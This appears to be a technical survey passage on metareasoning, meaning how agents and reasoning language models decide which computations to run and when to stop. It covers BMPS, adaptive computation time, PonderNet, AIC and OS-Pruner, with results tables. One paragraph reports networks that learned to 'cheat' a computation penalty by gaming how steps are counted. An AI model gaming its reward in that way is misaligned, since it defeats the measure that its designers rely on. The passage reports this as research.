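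The other two tasks are to choose among two to five uncertain actions, as in the experiment by Hay and colleagues, and to plan a route through a branching tree. Each location in the tree holds a reward of 1 or −1, which the agent can uncover for a penalty before it sets off. The table gives average scores after subtracting the penalty for computing. The planning scores are per step of the route.

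| Policy | Choosing among actions | Planning, trees of height 2–3 | Planning, trees of height 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | 0.373 | Too slow to calculate |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.367 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | | 0.368 |
| One-step | 0.60 | | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy chose among actions as well as BMPS did, and slightly better when the penalty for computing was very small. BMPS's advantage is that it also works on problems where actions share information. A standard deep reinforcement learning method scored only 0.58, although its neural network trained on more than 200,000 practice problems and BMPS trained on fewer than a fifth as many.

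The original blinkered policy can't work in planning because one location may lie on many routes, so uncovering its reward changes the value of all of them. The experimenters instead used a version that applies the policy's restriction repeatedly. After imagining one computation, the agent may imagine only later ones that concern the same routes, then only ones relevant to those, and so on, leaving out locations it has already passed. This version gained more than the one-step policy but less than BMPS.

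The comparison with the optimal policy covers only trees with up to 15 locations. On taller trees, calculating the optimal policy would have taken well over six hours, so nobody knows how far BMPS falls short of it there.

In the tornado example, the one-step estimate gives the first simulation of any city a value of zero. Evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits costs 20, and each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage. The manager should therefore evacuate any city whose chance is above 5%. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance from 10% to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good, so one simulation alone is worth nothing. Two reassuring simulations in a row lower it to 3.3%, and not evacuating then saves a third of a unit on average. Both simulations are reassuring 85.5% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.285 on average.

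BMPS made better evacuation decisions than an even split of simulations between cities in tests with 24 hours, 10 or 30 cities, and simulations lasting from 15 minutes to 16 hours. It took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation. In further tests with much faster simulations, BMPS often still did better when the time it spent choosing left it with only half as many simulations. It lost its advantage once a simulation took much less time than choosing one. These tests show that choosing which simulations to run can improve decisions, but they don't show how far ahead the chooser needs to look, because they compared BMPS only with an even split and not with another method of choosing.

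### What happens when the problem grows

BMPS's weakness is that it uses the value of perfect information, which takes exponentially longer to calculate exactly as the number of unknowns grows. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) reduces the work by splitting each planning problem in two. The agent first computes only what it needs to choose a destination, and then only what it needs to choose a path there. With five destinations and 17 locations on the way to each, it chooses among 22 computations instead of 85. The paper also presents a faster way to calculate the same values by merging neighbouring locations.

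| Method | Locations in the largest problem solved within eight hours |
|---|---|
| BMPS | 36 |
| BMPS, split in two | 180 |
| BMPS, split in two, with merging | 540 |
| One-step | 180 |
| One-step, split in two | 2,520 |

The one-step policy scaled much further, and being short-sighted did not measurably lower its score in these problems. With five destinations, the four versions that Consul and colleagues compared (BMPS and one-step, each with and without the split) scored between 204.4 and 206.6, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is probably because the rewards followed bell curves, with the widest spread at the destinations. A single look at a destination could reveal a reward large enough to change the agent's choice, so an estimate that considered only one look was rarely zero.

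The split relies on destinations mattering more than the paths to them. When the rewards at the destinations varied much more than those along the way, BMPS lost about 2.5% by splitting. When they varied only about a third as much, it lost 10%. In a harder test, a location on the way to each destination had a 10% chance of a loss of 1,500. An agent that committed to its destination lost 80 points on average. When Consul and colleagues let it change destination after finding the large loss, it gained 51, more than the 39 that BMPS gained without the split.

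They also corrected a flaw in the original formula, which counted the benefit of many future computations but the cost of only one, scaled by a fixed weight. As a result, the agent was too likely to investigate locations that many routes pass through, even if what it found there could not matter. In the new version, each part of the estimate includes the cost of all the computations whose benefit it counts.

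### Valuing a computation by what the agent can learn later

A computation may be worth less than it seems if the agent will be able to do it later anyway. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one containing two closed boxes and the other five. The agent chooses a room, then takes the contents of one box. If it must pick a box without looking, the rooms are equally good. If it can look into the boxes once it is inside, it should choose the room with five.

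Suppose that each box is equally likely to hold $0 or $100. The static value of a room is what the agent expects if it learns nothing more, which is $50 for both rooms. The dynamic value is what it expects if it can learn everything after entering. That is $75 for the small room, where at least one box holds $100 three times out of four, and about $96.90 for the large one. In general, if action $a$ leads to a choice among options with uncertain values $Q_b$, and the moves have certain outcomes,

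$$\text{static}(a) = \max_b \mathbb{E}[Q_b], \qquad \text{dynamic}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_b Q_b\right].$$

Sezener and Dayan prove that for any fixed set of computations the agent runs before acting, the expected value of an action lies between its static and its dynamic value. If the agent could look into just two boxes after entering the large room, it would expect $87.50.

They then value a computation by how much it is expected to raise the value of the best action, using either static or dynamic values. The two can disagree. Suppose the agent may look into one box before it picks a room. By static values, looking into any box is worth $25, because finding $100 would raise the value of the best action by the same amount in either room. By dynamic values, looking into a box in the large room is worth nothing, because the large room would still be the better choice even if that box were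 empty. Looking into a box in the small room is worth about $1.56, because finding $100 there would make the small room the better choice.

The bounds on actions are not bounds on computations. If there were only one room, with two boxes, looking into one box early would have a static value of $25 but a dynamic value of zero, because the agent could look just as well after entering. The true value of looking early therefore depends on how many looks the agent will still have.

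In tree search, Sezener and Dayan used these values to choose which position to simulate near the top of the tree, and used UCT below that. Earlier work in this line, including the Go program, valued computations only by their effect on the first move. Sezener and Dayan also count improvements to later moves, and with dynamic values their method takes later computations into account.

Both versions provably find the best first move given unlimited simulations. The proof gives little guidance on when to stop, because the model has no penalty for running a simulation.

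The first test used a tree with 128 final options and at most 128 simulations, so the agent could try each option about once. A move went in the intended direction only 75% of the time. Static values beat every other method when neighbouring options had similar rewards, partly because the method could use one result to judge several options. When the rewards were unrelated, static values tied with a Bayesian version of UCT and beat the rest. The test did not include dynamic values, which were too slow to calculate when moves were uncertain.

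The other test was peg solitaire on a 4×4 board with nine pegs, where the player tries to remove as many pegs as possible. Static values gave the best results with few simulations. With many simulations, dynamic values matched Thompson sampling, a leading method, and beat the others. The estimates worked best when they assumed a future similar to the real one, so an agent about to run out of simulations does better to assume it will learn nothing more, while an agent with plenty left does better to assume it will learn a lot.

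These results are measured in simulations, not time, and Sezener and Dayan concede that their calculations may only be worthwhile if each simulation takes a lot of computing. The dynamic version was also inexact, because it used an upper bound on the expected maximum and chose the simulation to which that bound was most sensitive.

### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | The future it imagines | What it needs | Where that fails |
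|---|---|---|---|
| Blinkered policy | Any number of computations about one action | Independent actions, a prior, and a model of what computations return | Planning, where one computation informs many routes |
| Prior-free limits | All remaining simulations on one action | Results between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution | Tree search, where results drift as the search improves |
| BMPS | A learned mixture of one more computation and perfect information | An exact model of the agent's own computations, and practice on similar problems | Large problems, where perfect information is slow to value |
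| Static and dynamic values | No further computations, or unlimited ones | A model of the moves, a prior, and the amount of noise in each simulation | Drifting results, and uncertain moves in the dynamic version |

Looking further ahead does not protect an agent from a wrong prior. Suppose A is worth 0.7 and the agent is certain that B succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. It believes that even perfect information would gain it nothing, so the blinkered policy, BMPS and the optimal policy all stop immediately. If B actually succeeds nine times out of ten, the agent never finds out. The prior-free limits avoid this problem once the agent has simulated B a few times, because they depend only on the results so far.

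A wrong model of the computations does similar damage. In the Go program, early results understate the strength of a move that depends on accurate play later, because UCT has not yet found that play. An agent that treats those results as a fair sample will overestimate how much it knows about the move. Hay and colleagues, and Sezener and Dayan, assume that the distribution of results stays fixed even though it drifts, and their tests suggest that this assumption does limited harm in the settings they tried.

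*Learning to select computations* acknowledges that BMPS assumes an exact model of the agent's own computations, and proposes learning that model as a next step. A designer can also learn the gain from a computation directly, without specifying a prior. *DeepJEPA* (2026) does this in a system that plans by predicting the results of candidate actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. During training, the developers measure how much each refinement reduces the error and train a component to predict that reduction. The trained system refines a prediction again only while the expected improvement exceeds a threshold. This rule needs no stated model, but it still looks only one refinement ahead.

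## Can a network learn which computations are worth doing?

DeepJEPA's trained component is a learned version of the one-step estimate. A designer can also leave out the estimate and train a controller by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on many problems. Training scores each attempt by the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for the computing used, and makes the choices from high-scoring attempts more likely. The controller then chooses directly from the current state of the calculation, without estimating what a computation is worth.

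Most of the search for good control then happens in training, and each decision at run time takes a single pass through a network, often a very small one. The score also arrives only at the end of an attempt, so training can credit a computation for what it made possible later. In the earlier example, a prize of 200 lay behind two doors, and the one-step policy never opened the first. A controller that at first opens each door it meets half the time opens both in a quarter of its attempts and gains 198 each time. Training on those scores makes it open the first door more often, without any estimate of what opening that door is worth. However, the controller has to find the prize by chance early in training. If it opened each door 1% of the time, it would find the prize about once in 10,000 attempts.

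### Learning when to stop

A recurrent neural network applies the same calculation repeatedly, each time starting from the state left by the previous step. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) made the number of steps depend on the input by adding a unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after every step. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99, and its answer is a weighted average of its answers after each step. If the numbers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the network stops after the third step, and the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and the remaining 0.6. Because the average changes smoothly with the weights, ordinary training by small corrections can adjust the stopping unit along with the rest of the network, without random trials. Training also adds a time penalty, which is a constant multiplied by the sum of the number of steps and the last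 weight (3.6 in this example).

In one test, the network received 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to decide whether the number of ones was odd. With a single step, it got nearly 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With Graves's method and a penalty constant of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. In predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, the method improved accuracy little, but the network took more steps at hard-to-predict points, such as the spaces between words.

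Graves found that the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the penalty constant, and that there was no obvious way to choose it. The form of the penalty matters too. In one variant, he treated the number output at each step as a probability of stopping and penalised the expected number of steps. His networks learned to "cheat" by outputting a number just below the threshold at the first step, then zeros for many steps, and then a number high enough to stop. If the first number is 0.98, a network that runs 20 steps in this way is penalised for only about 1.4. The last answer has a weight of only 0.02, but the networks made it large enough to dominate the average.

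*PonderNet* (2021) treats the number the network produces at each step as the probability of stopping there if it has not already stopped. During training, the network runs for many steps, and the method averages the errors of its answers, weighted by the probability of stopping at each step, whereas Graves's method averages the answers themselves. PonderNet also replaces his penalty with one that pushes the network towards a fixed chance of stopping, the same at every step.

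Weighting the errors in this way gives most of the training to the steps at which the network already tends to stop, which may lock in a stopping pattern learned early. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compares this kind of stopping with stopping learned by reinforcement learning, on binary addition. The PonderNet-style version was less accurate on problems unlike those in training, and its results varied more between runs. Its stopping often became almost deterministic, even though the training included a term that encouraged randomness.

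Graves's network and PonderNet learn when to stop but not what to compute next, because every step runs the same calculation.

### Learning what to compute

In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained a "manager" network to decide when to stop computing and which predictive model to consult. The task is to steer a simulated spaceship past up to five planets to its mothership with a single burst of its thrusters. A second network proposes a burst, a predictive model estimates where that burst would take the ship, and the second network uses the estimate to propose a better one. After each proposal, the manager either fires the thrusters or requests another prediction, which incurs a penalty.

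This is a metalevel Markov decision process like the one Hay and colleagues describe, but its state is a record of proposals and predictions instead of a set of probabilities. The manager therefore needs no prior and no model of what a prediction is likely to return. Reinforcement learning trains it to minimize the size of the final miss plus a penalty for making predictions.

With five planets, firing the first proposal without any prediction gave an average loss of 0.583. An agent that always ran a fixed number of rounds lowered this to 0.117 with a learned model of the ship's path, and to 0.068 with a perfect simulator. When each prediction added a penalty, the manager's total loss, penalties included, was typically 11% lower than that of the best fixed number of rounds with the learned model, and 15% lower with the simulator. The manager also ran more rounds on harder scenes.

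Choosing between models went less well. When the manager could consult either the learned path model or a much cruder one, only 9% of the versions that Hamrick and colleagues trained beat the best agent with a fixed number of rounds. The manager usually picked the more reliable model, but it had trouble balancing the two from step to step. Hamrick and colleagues partly blame a term in the training that rewards random choices. Without some randomness the manager may never discover which computations are useful, but the term also makes it consult models when it should fire.

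*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) trained the search procedure. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search keeps a visit count and an average result for each position, and a fixed rule such as UCT uses them to guide the next simulation. MCTSnet instead keeps a list of numbers for each position. Its networks learn how to fill in the list for a new position, how to update it using the positions that follow, which move to follow next, and how to turn the list at the starting position into a final move. The system learns what to compute but not when to stop, because the designer sets the number of simulations. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, small MCTSnet searches significantly outperformed ordinary Monte Carlo tree search.

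Training such a search is difficult because many choices lead to a single final move. A search of 100 simulations makes between several hundred and about 5,000 choices about where to go next, so the effect of any one choice is hard to detect among the others. Guez and colleagues reduce this noise by treating training as a sequence of smaller decisions, which is possible because the search can give an answer after every simulation. They accept some bias in exchange for less noise. An extreme version of this trade would credit each simulation only with the improvement it made immediately. That signal would be much less noisy, but it would train the network to follow the one-step estimate.

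### Stopping and acting as one decision

*Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) applies learned stopping to networks that control simulated robots and move through simple game worlds. The method, Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC), first turns what the robot or game player observes into a list of numbers, usually 256. A small block of calculations then refines the list up to eight times, without any new observations. After each refinement, one output gives the probability of each action, and another gives the probability of stopping to act. The stopping output takes very little computing because it is just a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

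Let $h_d$ be the probability of stopping at depth $d$ if the network has got that far, and $\pi_d(a)$ the probability it then gives to action $a$. The probability of stopping at depth $d$ and taking action $a$ is

$$p(a,d) = h_d \prod_{j<d}(1-h_j)\;\pi_d(a).$$

The network has to stop at the maximum depth, so $h_d$ is 1 there. Salla and Stepputtis give an example with a maximum of four refinements, where the first three stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25. The network stops at depth two with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. If it then gives some action a probability of 0.7, the probability of stopping at depth two and choosing that action is $0.48 \times 0.7 = 0.336$. The expected depth is 2.36.

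Because the depth and the action form a single decision, the reward that follows can train both. If stopping at depth two leads to a better result than the network usually gets in that state, training makes the network more likely to continue past depth one, stop at depth two, and choose that action. The training method also subtracts a penalty, which is a small constant times the expected depth as a fraction of the maximum. With a constant of 0.01, the penalty in the example is $0.01 \times 2.36/4 = 0.0059$.

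The penalty covers only the computation used for the current decision. The reward signal includes later task outcomes, but not the computation that later decisions will require. Training therefore overvalues a hasty action that leaves the robot needing a lot of further computation.

### How far ahead the training looks

Salla and Stepputtis also work out what a perfect controller would do at a single decision. Let $W_d$ be the reward the agent can expect if it acts after $d$ refinements, $c$ the price of each refinement, and $F_d$ the best result available from depth $d$ onwards, ignoring the price already paid. At the maximum depth $F_d$ equals $W_d$, and before that

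$$F_d = \max\{W_d,\; F_{d+1} - c\}.$$

The agent should stop when acting now is worth at least as much as the best later result minus the penalty for the next refinement. In their example, acting after one, two or three refinements is worth 0, 0 and 3, and each refinement carries a penalty of 1. Working backwards, $F_3 = 3$, $F_2 = 2$ and $F_1 = 1$, so the agent should continue to depth three. The one-step rule stops at depth one, just as it stops at the first of the two doors.

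AIC cannot use this recursion directly, because it does not know the values $W_d$. It learns from the outcomes of the depths it happens to try. Salla and Stepputtis derive how learning would change each stopping probability if the values were fixed. The change in $h_d$ is proportional to

$$S_d\,(U_d - \bar U_{>d}),$$

where $S_d$ is the probability of reaching depth $d$, $U_d = W_d - cd$ is the net reward for stopping there, and $\bar U_{>d}$ is the average net reward if the controller continues and then behaves as it does now. The VOC assumes that the agent continues optimally after a computation, whereas this training signal assumes that it continues with its present habits.

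In the three-depth example, the net rewards are −1, −2 and 0. Suppose the controller currently stops at depth two 80% of the time it gets there. Continuing past depth one is then worth $0.8 \times (-2) = -1.6$ on average, which is worse than the −1 from stopping, so training pushes the controller to stop at depth one. Training also teaches it not to stop at depth two, but only on runs that reach that depth. If the controller learns to stop at depth one before it learns this, it will rarely reach depth two and so will rarely get the chance to learn it. Once the chance of stopping at depth two falls below 50%, continuing past depth one is worth more than stopping there, and training pushes the controller towards the best plan, which is to continue to depth three.

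Training on outcomes can therefore teach a controller to take a step that doesn't help by itself, but only if the controller already tends to follow that step with a useful one. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence in small language models by first training the stopping output on which possible stopping points led to correct answers.

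### What adaptive stopping gained

Salla and Stepputtis tested AIC on eleven simulated control, navigation and puzzle tasks, and on one language task, judging whether one piece of text follows from another. AIC used an average of 3.3 refinements out of a maximum of eight. On four control and robotics tasks, it cut the time per decision by 31% to 44% compared with always refining eight times. On the language task, a version of AIC used about half as many refinements but cut the time by only 7.8%, because the frozen language model that reads the text takes up most of that time.

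These savings require longer training, which took 7.2 hours instead of 5.9 on a task of picking up a cube. Each decision then took 0.57 milliseconds instead of 0.92, so it would take about 13 million decisions to recover the extra 1.3 hours. A robot may benefit sooner, since reacting faster can matter more than the total amount of computing.

AIC earned a higher average reward than the best fixed-depth network on seven tasks, tied on one and earned less on four. Three of the seven gains and three of the four losses were statistically significant. The table shows six of the tasks.

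| Task | AIC's average refinements | AIC's reward | Best fixed network (refinements) | AIC's network with privileged stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 3.5 | 0.493 | 0.491 (4) | 0.676 |
| Ant robot in a maze | 3.2 | 0.521 | 0.510 (4) | 0.737 |
| Arranging objects in a scene | 5.1 | 0.417 | 0.408 (8) | 0.557 |
| Maze with decisions of similar difficulty | 2.2 | 0.678 | 0.692 (1) | 0.869 |
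| Stacking cubes, with rare slips | 1.9 | 0.592 | 0.634 (1) | 0.752 |
| Grid world with four rooms | 2.4 | 0.951 | 0.973 (8) | 0.973 |

The last column gives results for AIC's trained network when the depth is chosen using information from the simulator, such as whether the gripper is touching the cube or how close the ant is to a junction. This reference shows how much the same network could gain from better stopping, but it is not an upper limit.

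With a maximum of eight steps, AIC closed at most 17.6% of the gap between the fixed-depth network chosen under the same maximum and the reference. That result came from stacking cubes with rare slips, and on eight other tasks AIC closed between 1.3% and 9.2%. (With a maximum of two refinements, where there was less to gain, it closed 34.6% on one puzzle task.) Little of the gain on the cube task came from stopping. AIC also trains the network to predict future reward after every refinement, which improves the calculations that all its outputs share. In a separate experiment on the cube task, this extra training raised the reward by 0.031, while learned stopping changed it by 0.002. A network that always refined once did better than AIC there.

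On the cube-picking task, AIC refined about 1.8 times while the gripper approached and 6.2 times while it steadied the cube, the phase where computing helped most. Two extra refinements in the steadying phase raised the later reward by 0.053 on average. The nominal penalty for them was only 0.0025, so AIC probably still stopped too early there.

Much of AIC's benefit comes from how much it computes, and less comes from which decisions it refines most. Salla and Stepputtis forced AIC to act after one refinement on the decisions it had refined most. Across the nine tasks where AIC beat the fixed network with the same maximum number of refinements, this lowered the reward by 0.089 on average. Removing the same total number of refinements from randomly chosen decisions lowered it by 0.078.

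They also compared AIC with two short-sighted ways of stopping. One trains the stopping output to predict whether the next refinement will leave the action probabilities almost unchanged. AIC used fewer refinements than this method on all seven tasks, but its reward was clearly higher on only one, stacking cubes. The other, POGP, stops when the predicted gains from successive steps become small. On four simulated walking and running tasks, AIC earned almost the same reward as POGP with 22% to 28% fewer steps.

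These comparisons are weak evidence about whether AIC looks further ahead. An exact one-step rule never computes too long, so the extra steps must come from prediction errors or a smaller penalty for computing. The rule that watches the action probabilities was trained with no penalty for computing. A controller that looked further ahead would continue through an unhelpful step to reach a useful one, but the comparisons do not isolate such cases.

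### What the designer still decides

A learned controller's performance depends on its training tasks and settings. Salla and Stepputtis chose the weights for the depth penalty and the reward predictions on the cube-picking task and used them for all twelve tasks. In the four-room grid world, AIC did worse than a fixed network with the same average depth at all 20 combinations of weights they tried. In a puzzle task, a larger weight on the reward predictions turned a loss into a gain. Salla and Stepputtis also warn that AIC may stop too early in rare situations that the training data cover poorly, which may be where a robot most needs to keep computing.

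A learned controller is also trained for a particular penalty on computation. Hamrick and colleagues trained separate managers for different penalties, and Salla and Stepputtis built the penalty into the network's weights. A controller that calculates values explicitly, such as the one-step policy, can switch to a new penalty by changing one number.

The designer also fixes which computations the network can choose from. AIC can only run the same block again or act. Hamrick and colleagues' manager picks from models that someone else supplied, and MCTSnet explores moves with an exact model of the game. Changing the available computations can help more than improving the decision of when to stop. When Salla and Stepputtis restricted each refinement to part of the scene in the ant maze, the network closed 14.2% of the gap to the reference, compared with 6.3% for ordinary AIC at the same average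 depth. AIC's training could not have produced that restriction.

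## When should a language model stop reasoning, and can it learn to look ahead?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It writes the chain one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes time and computing power, so each further step is a computation worth running only if it improves the answer enough to justify them.

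When a language model works on one problem in a single chain of reasoning, the metalevel problem is small. The belief state is the question plus the text so far, and the model usually chooses only between writing another step and answering. Lin and colleagues' rover had a similar choice because its planner fixed the order of the computations. But a language model, unlike that planner, picks its tokens partly at random, so it can continue the same unfinished chain in many ways.

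### Pricing a finished chain

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, brought the value of computation (VOC) directly into the training of language models. Their method, RaM, gives a chain $z$ the reward

$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the right answer, $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $\gamma$ is the price of a token. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1% without the chain and 90% with it, the gain is $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. At the price that De Sabbata and colleagues used, 0.1 per token, that gain pays for 45 tokens.

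In each round of training, the model writes four chains for every question. The program keeps the chains that score above the average for their question and trains the model to write more like them. The term $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the same for all four chains, so it cancels in the comparison with the average. Training therefore favors the better chains of the four, but it doesn't check whether any of them was better than answering at once, unless one of them is empty.

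The length penalty is also large enough to favour short chains over more certain ones. An 80-token chain that gives the right answer a 90% probability scores lower than a 60-token chain that gives it 50%, because the 20 extra tokens subtract 2 from the score and the extra certainty adds only 0.59. The program can discard chains that end in a wrong answer, which limits the harm from lower certainty.

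De Sabbata and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logic. They compared RaM with STaR, an earlier method that keeps every reasoning chain with a right answer, however long. The accuracy figures are rescaled and averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per chain |
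|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8 | 262 |
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
| Llama 3B | RaM | 50.1 | 171 |
| Llama 8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4 | 254 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| Llama 8B | RaM | 63.5 | 146 |

A better test of control than shorter chains on every question is whether the model saves its tokens for the questions that need them. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it without a chain. After RaM training, the smaller model wrote 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones (72 against 145), compared with 34% fewer after STaR. The larger model wrote 36% fewer on easy questions under both methods, so RaM taught it to write less but not to distinguish better between easy and hard. On a set of exam questions from other fields, the larger model's accuracy fell from 40.2% under STaR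 to 36.4% under RaM, although the margins of error overlap.

De Sabbata and colleagues start from the one-step estimate of VOC but apply it to the whole chain as if it were a single computation. An early step therefore shares the credit for an answer that only a later step produces, which avoids the problem with the two doors. But the chain ends when the model produces the token that closes it, and no part of the system estimates along the way whether the next step is worth the computation.

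### Stopping when the answer is probably right

Most rules that do make this decision estimate how likely the current answer is to be right, and stop when the estimate passes a fixed threshold. Some use a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. Others predict whether the answer will stay the same until the end of the chain, or have a second language model judge whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. *Settle* (2026) uses no separate controller, but finds the point in each recorded chain after which the answer no longer changes and trains the model to stop reasoning there.

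A rule that stops a model once its answer is likely enough to be correct ignores how much more reasoning could help. It treats two unfinished chains of reasoning the same if each would give the right answer 60% of the time when stopped now, even if one is a line away from finishing a calculation and the other is repeating a failed argument.

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, compare stopping with continuing instead. Let $A_i$ be the probability that the model answers correctly if it stops after step $i$, let $\Delta L$ be the number of tokens in the next step, and let $\lambda$ be the price of a token. The value $V_i$ of a half-finished chain, ignoring the tokens already spent, satisfies the Bellman equation

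$$V_i = \max\{A_i,\; \mathbb{E}[V_{i+1} - \lambda\,\Delta L]\}.$$

The model can answer now, or it can write one more step and then continue optimally. The exact definition of the value of computation (VOC) compares these two options. Here $\lambda$ is the improvement in accuracy that each extra token must bring to be worth writing. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, a thousand more tokens must raise the chance of a right answer by one percentage point.

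Ehab and colleagues prove that the best threshold can be worse than the optimal rule by an arbitrarily large factor. They consider two equally common kinds of half-finished chain, both with the same small chance of being right if the model stops now. If the model continues, one kind reaches the right answer after a single token, while the other runs through a long passage to a wrong answer. For example, the chance of being right now could be 1%, the long passage 1,000 tokens, and the penalty 0.001 per token.

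- A threshold rule that stops in both cases earns 0.01.
- A threshold rule that continues in both cases earns 0.999 half the time and −1 the other half, or slightly less than zero on average.
- The optimal rule continues in the first case and stops in the second. It earns $(0.999 + 0.01)/2$, or about 0.50.

The optimal rule does 50 times better here, and a smaller initial chance with a long enough passage can make the ratio arbitrarily large. No threshold can separate the two cases, because they have the same score.

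The theorem shows that a rule should consider the value of continuing, but not that it should look more than one step ahead. In both cases in the proof, the next step is the last one, so the one-step estimate also makes the right choice.

Looking further ahead matters when a step helps only in combination with a later one, as with the two doors. For example, a model may spend one paragraph recalling how to multiply two polynomials and the next multiplying them. The first paragraph alone brings it no closer to a right answer.

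### Learning the value of continuing from recorded chains

Nobody can calculate the Bellman equation exactly for a language model, because the expectation covers every way the chain might continue. OS-Pruner learns a stopping rule from recorded chains instead:

1. The model writes full chains for about 40,000 competition mathematics problems.
2. After every paragraph of every chain, a program cuts the chain off, makes the model give a final answer and marks it.
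3. Training adjusts a small stopping component, which reads the model's internal activations at the end of each paragraph and outputs a probability of stopping. It also retrains the component's own copy of the model's last two layers. The model that writes the chains stays unchanged.

Because the program has already graded the answer at every stopping point, training can calculate the exact average reward of any stopping rule on a recorded chain, whereas Salla and Stepputtis's AIC learned only from the depths it tried. The reward gives answers at the end of the chain the same weight as the answer after the next paragraph, so training has no built-in limit on look-ahead.

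As with AIC, the learning signal depends on the current stopping rule, so good answers near the end of a chain have little weight if the rule usually stops earlier. Ehab and colleagues found a related problem when the penalty per token was low, where training from scratch got stuck on a rule that almost always continued to the end. They solved it by starting with a higher penalty and lowering it in stages.

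OS-Pruner was tested on three models. One is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger model R1. Another is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which writes shorter chains of reasoning. The third, DRPO-7B, is a version of the DeepSeek model that other researchers had already trained to be brief. The benchmarks are GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems of medium difficulty) and AIME (a hard contest for strong American high-school students). Each cell gives accuracy without and with OS-Pruner, and how much it shortened the chains. For each test, the figures are from the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length.

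| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 88.7 → 88.0, 59% shorter | 77.4 → 78.1, 61% shorter | 48.0 → 47.1, 7% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 → 92.7, 20% shorter | 92.3 → 89.4, 35% shorter | 67.5 → 66.0, 6% shorter |
| DRPO-7B | 91.5 → 91.0, 19% shorter | 85.6 → 85.7, 26% shorter | 44.4 → 36.9, 54% shorter |

Ehab and colleagues report token savings of 20% to 60% on most combinations of model and benchmark, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points. Every model saved more on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. On AIME, the stopping rule saved almost nothing with two of the models, which makes sense if hard problems need the extra reasoning. With the third, it saved half the tokens, but accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

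OS-Pruner, which compares stopping with continuing, helped the DeepSeek model most. On MATH-500, three threshold rules left reasoning chains of 2,027 to 2,348 tokens at about 77% accuracy, while OS-Pruner left chains of 1,325 tokens at 78%. The advantage disappeared with GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the threshold rule that uses a second language model as a judge reached 82.9% accuracy with 2,181 tokens, and OS-Pruner reached 82.7% with 2,189.

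A model doesn't always stop reasoning when the stopping rule is triggered. In these tests, the program began the answer section with the start of a boxed answer, which the model had to complete. When Ehab and colleagues removed this constraint, the two 7-billion-parameter models often continued reasoning in the answer section if the rule had stopped them early. GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction and gave only an answer.

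OS-Pruner needs a separately trained rule for each trade-off between quality and length. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) instead trains one stopping component that takes the trade-off as an input and covers a whole range of them. The method applies to the reasoning an agent does before a single action, and scores that action by whether it matches a reference. Like OS-Pruner, it leaves the reasoning model unchanged and adds up the rewards for every possible stopping point.

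### Forecasting thousands of tokens ahead

A stopping rule can also look ahead explicitly. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that reads the reasoning so far and forecasts how likely the model is to be right if it continues. The add-on makes one forecast for every 512 additional tokens, up to 8,192.

The forecasts feed an index like the one for Pandora's box. If $t$ more tokens would lead to a right answer with probability $p$, and each token costs $\lambda$, Weitzman's equation becomes $p(1 - g) = \lambda t$, so the index is

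$$g = 1 - \frac{\lambda t}{p}.$$

The program uses the $t$ that maximizes this index and continues as long as the index is above the value of the best answer so far.

Suppose the current answer is worth 0.05, and each block of 512 tokens carries a penalty of 0.05. The forecast value is still 0.05 after one more block, but 0.8 after six. Looking one block ahead gives an index of $1 - 0.05/0.05 = 0$, so the program would stop. Looking six blocks ahead gives $1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$, so it continues. The one-step estimate fails in this case, but Re-FORC handles it if the forecast is accurate.

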